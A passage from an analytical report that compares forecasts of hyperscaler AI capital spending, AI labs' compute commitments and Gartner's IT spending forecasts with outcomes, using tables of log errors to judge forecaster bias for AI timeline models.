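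Jander (2025), in *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026*, explained in April 2025 why the research firm Futuriom expected capex to fall. Capex at Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft was about to pass 22% of revenue, compared with an average of 11–16% over the previous four years. If the ratio returned to its historical average, capex could drop by as much as 27%. Futuriom told clients to expect a pullback of 20–30%, though Jander allowed that the fall might be smaller.

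The table compares these forecasts with growth in the four companies' total spending, using the midpoint of company guidance for 2026. Dell'Oro, TrendForce and Futuriom also cover other companies, so the errors shown for their forecasts are approximate.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Year forecast | Forecast growth | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | Consensus | 2024 | 20% | 62% | +0.30 |
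| March 2024 | Dell'Oro | 2024 | 17% | 62% | +0.33 |
| Start of 2025 | Consensus | 2025 | 20% | 66% | +0.32 |
| April 2025 | Futuriom | 2026 | −20% to −30% | 75% | +0.78 to +0.92 |
| October 2025 | TrendForce | 2026 | 24% | 75% | +0.35 |
| November 2025 | TrendForce | 2026 | 40% | 75% | +0.22 |
| January 2026 | Goldman Sachs | 2026 | 36% | 75% | +0.25 |
| January 2026 | Bank of America | 2026 | 36% | 75% | +0.25 |
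| January 2026 | Consensus (Wells Fargo) | 2026 | 34% | 75% | +0.27 |
| January 2026 | Chip sales (Wells Fargo) | 2026 | 49% | 75% | +0.16 |
| February 2026 | TrendForce | 2026 | 61% | 75% | +0.09 |

The choice of series doesn't change the picture. Vanguard's actuals would make the consensus errors for 2024 and 2025 +0.27 and +0.36.

The 20% figure is close to the growth rate before the boom. Spending in Vanguard's series grew about 17% a year between 2020 and 2023, including a 3% fall in 2023, so analysts in early 2024 were in effect forecasting a return to normal growth. That was defensible the first time, but they made the same forecast a year later, after spending had grown 62%. This suggests that they treated 2024 as an exception rather than the start of a new pattern, as regime-blindness would lead them to do.

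Simple extrapolation would have beaten the analysts' consensus once the boom had begun, but it would have done far worse in 2024, the only year in this record when the trend broke. Assuming that each year would repeat the previous year's growth rate would have given log errors of +0.02 for 2025 and +0.06 for 2026. The same rule would have given an error of +0.51 for 2024, because it would have projected a repeat of 2023's small fall. Epoch AI's trend of 72% growth a year, fitted to the period from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, would also have been almost exactly right for 2026.

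In its other estimate, Wells Fargo inferred growth of 49% from sales at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. That estimate's error was 40% smaller than the consensus forecast's. Bank of America recommended TSMC's own investment plans as an indicator because the company talks to all the hyperscalers and has to risk its money before they do. One good result for one year is weak evidence, but a supplier's order book has an advantage over an analyst's model because it records what customers have already ordered.

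All eleven log errors are positive, but they are weaker evidence of caution than eleven independent errors would be. Every forecaster in the table was forecasting much the same few companies, so a single decision by Amazon moves all of their errors together. Spending has also become more concentrated. According to S&P Global (2026), the five hyperscalers accounted for 13% of capex in the S&P 500 in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts expect 52% by 2028.

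A fairer count is three observations, one for each year. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, and each year were independent, they would be too low three years running one time in eight. Even counting three observations overstates the evidence, because the years belong to the same boom and whatever surprised analysts in 2024 probably surprised them again in 2025.

### Guidance and the analysts who follow it

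Forecasts for individual companies allow a cleaner comparison because the forecast and the spending cover the same company. S&P Global's *Big Tech Earnings Reviews* (2025) gives the consensus forecast for 2025 as of early November 2024. Fitzgerald collected the guidance that the companies published in early 2025. The table compares both with the money spent, in billions of dollars. It leaves out Microsoft, whose guidance covers a financial year that ends in June.

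| Company | Consensus, November 2024 | Guidance, early 2025 | Spent in 2025 | Log error of consensus | Log error of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 58.7 | 75 | 91.5 | +0.44 | +0.20 |
| Amazon | 85 | 105 | 134.7 | +0.46 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 50.7 | 60–65 | 72.2 | +0.35 | +0.14 |
| All three | 194.4 | 242.5 | 298.4 | +0.43 | +0.21 |

Analysts' forecasts were too low for all three companies. About half of their total error disappeared as soon as the companies announced their plans, and the other half came from the companies spending more than they had announced. The companies themselves underestimated their spending for the year by about 23%, so outsiders' lack of information can't explain all of the error.

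Microsoft's experience was similar. In early 2025 it forecast spending of $80 billion for the financial year ending that June, and told investors that spending would grow more slowly the following year. Edwards reports that Microsoft spent $72.4 billion in the first half of that year. Even if spending rose no further in the second half, the full-year total would be about 80% more than the $80 billion forecast for the year before.

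Analysts mostly repeated what the companies told them. Their consensus forecast for Alphabet's 2025 spending was $58.7 billion in November 2024 and had not changed three months later, when the company announced plans to spend $75 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). Their average forecast for Amazon's 2024 spending was $75 billion that November, the figure Amazon had given in October. Amazon spent 12% more than that, so the analysts had repeated the company's error with less than two months of the year left.

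Analysts also raised their forecasts for 2026. During the third-quarter earnings season of 2025, the consensus rose from $465 billion to $527 billion. In early February 2026 the companies issued guidance of around $650 billion, and Amazon's share, $200 billion, was well above Wall Street's estimates (Angelo, 2026). By 10 February the median estimates had passed $600 billion, according to LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026). Later that month TrendForce forecast $178.3 billion for Alphabet and $124.5 billion for Meta, just below the midpoints of the companies' own ranges, $180 billion and $125 billion.

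The companies then raised their guidance twice more, as successive tallies by Fitzgerald show (in billions of dollars):

| Company | Spent in 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 140+ (estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
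| Total | 416.4 | 640+ | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The total rose by about 0.12 on the log scale from January to October, or by 0.10 without Microsoft, whose January figure was Fitzgerald's estimate. That is half the error in the early-2025 guidance, so the companies were better at predicting 2026, or at least more willing to announce large numbers. The upper end of the total fell in October for the first time that year.

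In a few cases, analysts predicted higher spending before the companies did. In May 2026 Amazon still planned to spend $200 billion, but TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) forecast more than $230 billion. Amazon raised its figure to $220 billion in July, so TrendForce was right to predict an increase, though its forecast was perhaps slightly too high.

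Goldman Sachs came closest, though not with its official forecast. In December 2025 its strategists compared AI spending with past technology booms and concluded that the 2026 consensus could be as much as $200 billion too low, which would put the total at $727 billion. That would be 83% growth from the $398 billion Goldman used for 2025, a log error of −0.04. The strategists presented this figure as a possible upside, and the bank's published forecast a month later was $539 billion.

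TrendForce's latest forecast goes further beyond guidance and may be the first in its series to prove too high. In early August 2026, *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) forecast that nine companies, the eight from TrendForce's earlier releases plus ByteDance, would spend $886.7 billion that year. It attributed nearly 90% of the total, or about $800 billion, to the five American companies. This agrees with the Wall Street consensus later that month, which had the same five spending $330 billion in the first half and $469 billion in the second.

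In mid-October TrendForce raised its forecast for the nine companies' total spending to $957 billion, a 106% increase. If the five American companies spend $800 billion, the four Chinese ones would have to spend nearly $160 billion to reach that total, compared with about $90 billion implied in August. Otherwise the American companies would have to exceed their guidance, which they left almost unchanged two weeks later. Over twelve months TrendForce has raised its growth forecast from 24% to 106%, and after being too low five times it may well be overcorrecting.

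### One firm's review of low forecasts

In July 2026 the analyst firm Creative Strategies published *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), a review of its own forecasts and many by third parties from 2023 and 2024, at the start of the boom. The review separates errors from revisions. A newer forecast shows that expectations have changed, but only an outcome can prove the old one wrong.

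Forecasters did much better on broad chip and cloud markets than on hyperscaler capex, presumably because AI was a small part of the total and errors elsewhere could offset errors about AI. A forecast from late 2023 put 2024 sales of memory chips at about $130 billion, and they reached $165 billion, a log error of +0.24. A model from January 2024 predicted total semiconductor sales of $645 billion in 2024 and $718 billion in 2025. Actual sales were $630.5 billion and $795.6 billion, so the log errors were −0.02 and +0.10. Spending on public cloud services was also roughly as forecast.

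The longer-range forecasts look far worse. In May 2024 one model projected worldwide data-centre capex of $500 billion in 2027. Creative Strategies now expects $1.18 trillion that year from seven companies alone. This compares two forecasts, since 2027 hasn't happened yet. But the four largest spenders will pass $700 billion in 2026, and even after subtracting Amazon's warehouses and other unrelated investment, the $500 billion forecast for the whole world is almost certainly too low already.

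Bajarin attributes the forecasting errors to models that were too narrow. In March 2023 one forecaster estimated that developers would build 40 to 60 large AI models over the next year or two, and calculated how many chips those projects would need. This was a sensible way to estimate demand for training, but it left out most of the demand for inference (running finished models for users), which grew as the chips became available. The forecasters also missed how much computing power AI agents would use. Spending estimates based on known uses will be too low when new uses appear, and too high if an expected use fails to develop.

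Forecasters also misjudged supply. In August 2023 one expected the industry to be able to package 25,000 to 30,000 wafers of advanced chips a month in 2025, and saw little chance that packaging would limit production after 2024. By January 2025, TSMC alone was expected to have capacity for over 80,000 a month by the end of that year. Yet in July 2026 TSMC still described packaging as tight enough to limit its customers' growth. The forecasters underestimated how quickly manufacturers could expand, and underestimated demand by even more. Higher component prices also raised spending.

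The industry overestimated how quickly businesses would adopt AI, although it had underestimated spending on hardware. In one survey, chief technology officers expected almost universal use by the end of 2024. In later surveys of chief information officers, 30% of companies had AI in production in 2024 and 39% in 2025.

Creative Strategies chose to review past hardware forecasts while estimates were rising, when most earlier forecasts would look too low. Bajarin ends by asking "what if even today we are not bullish enough". That is a reasonable worry, but a review of the upswing can't show whether today's forecasts are also too low.

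### Estimates for 2027 and the plateau after it

Analysts have revised their estimates of 2027 spending even more than those for earlier years. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Dow Jones, 2026) reports a Barron's analysis that compared the first consensus estimate for each hyperscaler's 2027 financial year with the estimate in August 2026. The average increase across the five companies was 183%, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. Alphabet's estimate rose the most, from $82 billion to $301 billion, and Microsoft's rose the least, by 78%.

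The 33% suggests that analysts started too low on these companies even in more ordinary times, with a log error of nearly 0.3 if the later estimates were about right. This supports the idea that analysts are somewhat cautious all the time, as well as regime-blind. But the decade includes the first years of the AI boom, and all five companies grew into giants over that period. Analysts might have started too high on companies that did badly, and a study of hyperscalers would leave those companies out.

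The revisions occur because forecasts of AI spending repeatedly predict fast growth in the year for which companies have begun to describe their plans, then a sharp slowdown.

| Forecast | Growth in the first year | Growth in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October 2025 | 61% (2025) | 24% (2026) |
| Goldman Sachs, January 2026 | 36% (2026) | 17% (2027) |
| Bank of America, January 2026 | 36% (2026) | 15% (2027) |
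| Lee and Greenbaum, 2026 | 32% (2027) | 21% (2028) |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | 90% (2026) | 50% (2027) |
| Consensus, from Vanguard | 42% (2027) | 9% (2028) |

The consensus forecast barely changes after 2028. Growth in Lee and Greenbaum's scenario slows more gradually, to 4% in 2031. In May 2026, American Century found the same pattern in estimates from the data vendor FactSet, with growth peaking at 78% in 2026 and then dropping sharply. Goldman Sachs' economists expect AI investment to rise from 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027, but only to 2.8% in 2028.

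Even a large forecast can imply that annual spending will level off. In June 2026 Goldman Sachs sharply raised its estimates and projected that four companies would spend more than $5 trillion through the end of the decade (investingLive, 2026). If that total starts in 2026, subtracting this year's $730 billion leaves about $4.3 trillion for the next four years, or just under $1.1 trillion a year. That is hardly more than the consensus forecast for the same companies in 2027.

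Analysts have repeatedly forecast a slowdown in spending growth that has so far not happened. In December 2025 they expected year-on-year growth in quarterly capex to fall from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026, but it was 84% in the third quarter. In January 2026 Goldman Sachs expected spending to reach $629 billion in 2027, a level that the four largest companies will pass in 2026. After a year of 62% growth, the consensus forecast was 20% for the next year. After a year of 66%, it was 34%, and after a year of 75%, it implies about 42% for 2027. Analysts have forecast a smaller slowdown each time, but they have still assumed that growth would fall to roughly between a third and three-fifths of its previous rate.

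The assumption that growth will slow must come true eventually, because spending can't grow 75% a year for long. Analysts have been bad at timing the slowdown since 2023, but that doesn't show they are wrong to expect one. The consensus for 2028 to 2030 therefore gives a timeline model almost no information about when growth will slow.

Current forecasts for 2027 differ more than those for earlier years, partly because they cover different companies. The investment bank Jefferies put the consensus for the big four at $1.04 trillion in November, according to *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers six companies. Morgan Stanley expects about $1.6 trillion from eight, though the headline of Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies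 Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026) attributes the whole sum to four. A modeler who used the headline's figure for four companies would start with a log error of perhaps −0.4, even if every analyst was right.

In October, TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth in spending by its nine companies from 50% to 60%, which brings the total to over $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes the change to higher prices for servers and components, and to suppliers asking for payment in advance. All of these could raise spending without anyone buying more machines. Advance payments would also lower the 2028 total, because they move spending to an earlier year.

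The boom has not yet had a real downturn. The nearest case is 2023, when the total slipped by 3% and Amazon was still cutting back after its expansion during the pandemic. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the capex race may peak in 2026, or at least pause, as lenders become more nervous about financing it. Futuriom made a similar forecast a year earlier that had the largest error of any here, but that is not evidence about whether Wood is right. If spending by the four companies fell 20% in 2027 instead of growing 42% as the consensus predicts, the consensus would have a log error of −0.57, nearly as large as its errors for 2025 and 2026 combined.

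## Spending plans announced by AI labs against what was built

Hyperscalers have spent more than they told investors they would. Nobody can yet say the same of the AI labs, because their multi-year plans keep changing and none has reached its end date. OpenAI's headline figure for future spending was $1.4 trillion in late 2025, about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July. Anthropic's signed commitments grew from roughly $100 billion to $900 billion in under a year.

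### Why a lab's plan is not like guidance

A hyperscaler can pay for most of the spending in its guidance from its existing business, but a lab still has to earn or raise much of the money. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. OpenAI expected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. Even with that growth, it expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in. Partners would finance much of the construction on top of that.

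EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the company's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, slightly less than these payments. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that customers can mostly cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In mid-November Anthropic was offering 801 million new shares at $70–78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Selling them all would raise $56–63 billion before fees, which is also less than the $70.7 billion due.

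Much of the labs' money comes from their own suppliers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. It also announced a strategic partnership with Amazon and new computing capacity with Nvidia. Anthropic made a similar deal with Amazon in April 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Amazon promised up to $25 billion of new investment, $20 billion of it dependent on milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years. If suppliers lost confidence, a lab's funding and its spending plans would shrink at the same time.

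Headline totals can also include capacity that the lab can cancel. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. InterCapital included the full term's payments, about $45 billion, in its total of Anthropic's commitments. But either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion, a twelfth of that $45 billion.

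### OpenAI's changing totals

In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chip production. This is the largest figure linked to OpenAI, but the company never announced a programme of that size, and no known contract resulted from the talks. The episode shows how loosely people use such figures, but a modeler shouldn't count it as a failed forecast, since it was a press report about fundraising.

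OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025 as a four-year, $500 billion programme of AI data centres. Eighteen months later, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) reported that the project faced serious risks and that its organisers had yet to prove they could build it at full scale.

In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). The lower figure may not be a cut, because the earlier one covered about three more years. OpenAI could in principle spend $600 billion by 2030 and the other $800 billion by late 2033. But anyone who had entered $1.4 trillion in a model that ended in 2030 would have started with an error of −0.85 on the log scale, even if OpenAI then spent exactly what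 it told investors.

The total soon rose again, according to Hess's July article, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (2026). The July presentation that Stan describes gives $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan cautions that the February figure covered "compute" and the July one "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may be a change of definition. The headline of 鲍 and 张's *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* could also be misread as saying that OpenAI will spend $750 billion in 2030 alone, which would be more than twice the revenue it expects that year.

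Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who put the company's compute budget for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times the previous year's spending. If OpenAI spends that much and its spending then grows at a steady rate, a five-year total of $600 billion requires growth of about 45% a year after 2026, and $856 billion requires about 65%. Even the larger plan therefore implies much slower growth than the tripling budgeted for 2026.

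The difference between 45% and 65% is large enough to affect a forecast date. In the earlier example of a threshold five years away at the original rates, with hardware improving 1.4× a year, using the larger total brings the date forward by about five months if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, and by about 16 months if it depends fully on compute. This assumes that training compute follows OpenAI's spending and that these growth rates continue past 2030. OpenAI made this revision in five months. Whitfill and colleagues' timeline model uses a still older version of OpenAI's plan, from September 2025.

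### OpenAI's near-term targets

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet check the $50 billion figure. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing by June, but it doesn't publish quarterly accounts.

Capacity gives some indication of progress. Companies often measure data centres by the electrical power they can draw, in gigawatts (GW). OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Its internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. Epoch AI uses 12 GW at the end of 2027 as an illustration, which would require capacity to grow 2.5× a year from 2025. Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. If they are right, OpenAI would have to add 6–7 GW in 2027 to reach 12 GW, more than three times its total capacity in 2025.

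Several of the largest sites will come too late to contribute much:

- In Georgia, OpenAI is designing a campus that will draw 3.2 GW. The power will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to 秦 (2026), in *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出*.
- In New Mexico, builders are working on a Stargate site that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in the last quarter of 2028. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million in total at the end of 2025.
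- In Shackelford County, Texas, construction of the Stargate Frontier campus was well under way in October 2026. But it was only in November that the state permitted a gas plant large enough to run it, as Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way*, reports. The previous permit covered less than half of the power the campus needs.

Most of the growth in 2027 would have to come from elsewhere. OpenAI has contracts with Oracle for 6 GW, but most of that was still in development in September 2026, according to 鲍 and 张. Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 GW of OpenAI's first custom chips in its 2027 financial year, but has warned that the timing will depend on land, power and finished buildings. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports another contract for 0.46 GW of AMD chips. On these figures, 10 GW by the end of 2027 is possible, but only if nearly everything arrives on time.

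Demand doesn't seem to be the limit. In September OpenAI still considered itself very short of compute, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said supply was meeting only about 70% of demand. Oracle also needs money to build what it has promised. It planned to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders after a quarter in which it spent $23.7 billion more cash than it brought in. OpenAI's capacity in 2027 depends partly on whether investors keep financing Oracle.

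### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's plans are easier to examine because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before its stock market listing, but reporters took very different totals from it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range of $542–567 billion. Kahn gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion once chip leases are included. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, up from a comparable total of $895.4 billion in an earlier version. Most of the difference from the press figures therefore comes from what each total includes.

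Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that between the end of 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's fixed or minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion. Leases it had signed but not yet begun rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Anthropic added about $245 billion of minimum obligations after June. These measures overlap, so adding them up would count some payments twice. Forlini dates $417 billion of the deals to the end of 2025, but Anthropic had far less than that under contract at the time, so a modeler who used Forlini's date would miss most of the growth.

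Anthropic projects that it will incur $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion by the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, so only about half of the total matters to a forecast for this decade. Some of its agreements for power and data centres run for 20 years, while its leases of chip equipment from Broadcom run for five. The later payments are therefore probably a better guide to buildings and electricity than to how many chips Anthropic will have.

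Much of Anthropic's spending commitment is firm. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). But it pays only as the providers deliver, so a late data centre would push the spending into a later year without changing the contracted total.

The $70.7 billion due over the next four quarters looks achievable. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. (Kahn reports $9.7 billion for the first half on research computing alone, but $8.9 billion fits better with the quarterly figures.) To reach $70.7 billion, spending would have to grow about 24% a quarter, and it grew by more than 70% between the second quarter and the third.

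Anthropic may also be more cautious than its totals suggest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. If so, its commitments are closer to a minimum than to a central forecast. But those commitments have grown about ninefold since then, so either Anthropic's low-growth scenario has become far more optimistic or the company now accepts more risk than Amodei described.

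### From announcement to operation

A company announces a data centre, signs contracts for it, has it built and then switches it on. The table gives the share of each plan that had reached each of these four stages by late 2026, as far as the companies have disclosed it.

| Plan | Announced | Contracted | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate (January 2025) | $500 billion | Total undisclosed, but includes sites under OpenAI's 6 GW of Oracle contracts | Most of the 6 GW still in development | Less than half of the 6 GW |
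| OpenAI's commitments (late 2025) | $1.4 trillion | Over 70% | Undisclosed | About 4%, judged by spending |
| Anthropic's commitments (November 2026) | $900.9 billion | 100% | Undisclosed | None yet paid; 8% due by September 2027 |

The 70% comes from 秦, who counts over $1 trillion of agreements with Oracle, Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Amazon and others. That figure is probably too high, because an agreement isn't always a binding order. The published amounts for two of the largest contracts are $138 billion with Amazon over eight years and $250 billion with Microsoft with no stated schedule, together 28% of the $1.4 trillion.

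The 4% figure assumes that OpenAI spends its planned $50 billion in 2026. It understates how much OpenAI's partners have built, since a lab that rents a data centre pays for it over many years. Gigawatts are a better guide to construction. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Amazon and TensorWave cover about 8.5 GW. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a lease that brings the total to about 18.5 GW, if none of the contracts overlap. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, about a tenth of that total. If it reaches 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, it will have around 30%. The share of these contracts in operation must be lower, because OpenAI's capacity includes some that it rents from other companies.

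Some of the capacity that AI labs have announced is operating. OpenAI says its campus in Abilene, Texas, is running at scale and training frontier models, and Anthropic opened the first data centre under its own leasing programme in 2026. But most of the capacity the two labs have signed for doesn't exist yet.

### Whether the long plans err high

The record is too short to show whether labs' multi-year plans are inflated or their one-year plans reliable. No multi-year plan has finished, so a log error can't be calculated for any of them. Stargate's runs to January 2029, and OpenAI's current total runs to the end of 2030. Revisions to the plans don't settle the question either, since OpenAI's total went down once and then up, while Anthropic's commitments have only grown.

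Only one short-term forecast has a published outcome. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic would spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion, a log error of −0.07. The forecast was close, but it covered a single quarter that was already half over. OpenAI's forecast of $50 billion for 2026 will be the first full-year test.

There are still good reasons to trust the near-term plans more. Anthropic obtains compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so its existing orders largely determine what it will have next year. Those orders could also prove too small. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it has underestimated its compute needs before, and a lab short of compute will buy more if it can.

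Plans for 2028 and later need chips, power, buildings and finance to be ready at the same time, and a delay in any one of them delays the rest. Late delivery is therefore more likely than early delivery, even if the labs' estimates of demand are right. The labs could also all fall short at once, since OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on Amazon for money and computing capacity, and on Broadcom and Nvidia for chips. If both labs missed their 2030 plans, a forecaster should count the two misses as little more than one failed forecast.

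## Market forecasts and investment plans before the AI boom

Decades of older technology forecasts can already be compared with results, unlike the labs' long-term plans. Some kinds of forecast have been too high and others too low. Gartner has tended to overestimate total IT spending, mainly because it missed downturns. Stock analysts looking several years ahead expect too much of the companies they like best. But companies usually spend a little more in the coming year than they first tell survey-takers. A correction that improves one kind of forecast can therefore make another kind worse.

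### Gartner's record from 2009 to 2025

Every quarter Gartner forecasts worldwide spending on devices, software, services, data-centre equipment and telecoms. The table compares the growth it forecast at the start of each year with the growth it reported a year later. The forecasts for 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2015 come from press coverage: *Gartner and Forrester Now Forecast 2009 Decline in IT Spending* (Davis, 2009), *Worldwide IT spending to grow 4.6 per cent in 2010* (domain-b, 2010), *A Happier IT Forecast from Gartner for the New Year* (Thomas, 2011) and *Global IT spending to grow 2.4% in 2015* (domain-b, 2015). The data-centre columns start in 2013 because Gartner's earlier tables divided hardware differently.

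Growth is in per cent and misses are in percentage points, negative when the forecast was too high.

| Year | All IT, forecast | All IT, outcome | Miss | Data centres, forecast | Data centres, outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.5 | −4.6 | −5.1 | – | – | – |
| 2010 | 4.6 | 5.4 | +0.8 | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 5.1 | 6.9 | +1.8 | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 3.7 | 1.2 | −2.5 | – | – | – |
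| 2013 | 4.2 | 0.4 | −3.8 | 4.5 | −0.3 | −4.8 |
| 2014 | 3.1 | 1.9 | −1.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | −1.8 |
| 2015 | 2.4 | −5.8 | −8.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 3.0 | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| 2017 | 2.7 | 3.8 | +1.1 | 2.6 | 4.4 | +1.8 |
| 2018 | 4.5 | 3.9 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 11.3 | +10.7 |
| 2019 | 3.2 | 0.5 | −2.7 | 4.2 | −2.7 | −6.9 |
| 2020 | 3.4 | −3.2 | −6.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| 2021 | 6.2 | 9.0 | +2.8 | 6.2 | 11.4 | +5.2 |
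| 2022 | 5.1 | −0.2 | −5.3 | 4.7 | 12.0 | +7.3 |
| 2023 | 2.4 | 3.3 | +0.9 | 0.7 | 7.1 | +6.4 |
| 2024 | 6.8 | 7.7 | +0.9 | 7.5 | 39.4 | +31.9 |
| 2025 | 9.8 | 10.3 | +0.5 | 23.2 | 48.9 | +25.7 |

Gartner overestimated the growth of total IT spending in ten of the 17 years. Its overestimates averaged 3.7 percentage points and its underestimates 1.3. Across all 17 years, its forecasts were too high by an average of 1.7 points, which is about two standard errors from zero, so bad luck is a possible but not very convincing explanation.

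Most of the bias comes from a few bad years. Spending fell in five of the 17 years, and Gartner didn't forecast a fall at the start of any of them. Its four largest misses were all in years of decline. Without those four, the average miss is only about a quarter of a point, though leaving out the worst years would improve any forecaster's average. The median miss across all 17 years is −1.2 points, which suggests that Gartner was mildly optimistic in ordinary years too.

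A forecaster can be right in most years and still too high on average without misjudging anything. In January 2020, Gartner (2020) called a recession "still not the most likely scenario", which was reasonable at the time. But if bad years are rarer than good ones and much further from normal, the most likely outcome is better than the average outcome, so someone who always publishes the most likely outcome will overestimate on average. A timeline model that uses expected values should add some chance of a downturn to such forecasts.

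Forecasts were slow to adjust to the 2009 recession. In October 2008, Gartner (2008) presented 2.3% growth in IT spending as its worst case for the following year, down from an earlier projection of 5.8%. It cut the figure to 0.5% in February and to a 3.8% fall around the end of March. By July it expected a 6% fall, according to *Gartner, Forrester Chop IT Spending Forecasts Again* (Prickett Morgan, 2009). The final figure was a 4.6% fall, nearly seven points below the worst case from the previous autumn.

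Gartner's competitors did no better. IDC, another large market-research firm, had cut its growth forecast from 5.9% to 4.2% and then to 2.6%, according to Internet News' *IT Spending Projections Revised Down Again*. Forrester, a third firm, changed its forecast for American IT purchases from 1.6% growth to a 3.1% fall. By July it expected a 5.1% fall in the United States and had lowered its worldwide forecast from a 3% fall to a 10.6% fall in three months. A modeler who averaged the three firms' forecasts in autumn 2008 would have gained almost nothing, because all three had failed to predict the same recession.

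Gartner then underestimated the recovery. In mid-2009 it expected spending to grow 2.3% in 2010, but spending grew 5.4%. *Global IT Spending to Grow 5.3 Percent in 2010* (Burt, 2010) reports Gartner's early forecast for 2011 as 4.2%, and the outcome was 6.9%. Gartner's errors changed from overestimates to underestimates when the market turned, as one would expect if its forecasts did not anticipate such changes.

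Gartner's two-year-ahead forecasts stayed even closer to normal growth. Seven of its start-of-year releases between 2013 and 2022 include one, and all seven forecasts lie between 2.6% and 5.0%. Gartner (2018), for example, forecast 2.7% for 2019, and Gartner (2019) forecast 2.8% for 2020. Actual growth in the seven forecast years ranged from −3.2% to 9.0%. Gartner was in effect publishing a long-run average. Today's consensus capex forecasts may flatten out at the end for a similar reason.

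Such forecasts still have some value. Between 2010 and 2025, Gartner's forecasts of growth in total IT spending missed by 2.6 percentage points on average, while assuming that each year would repeat the previous year's growth would have missed by 4.7. An unusually good or bad year was usually followed by a more ordinary one, so Gartner's habit of predicting a return to normal worked fairly well. Simple extrapolation has beaten the analysts in the AI boom because fast growth was followed by more fast growth.

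### The same firm was too low on data centres

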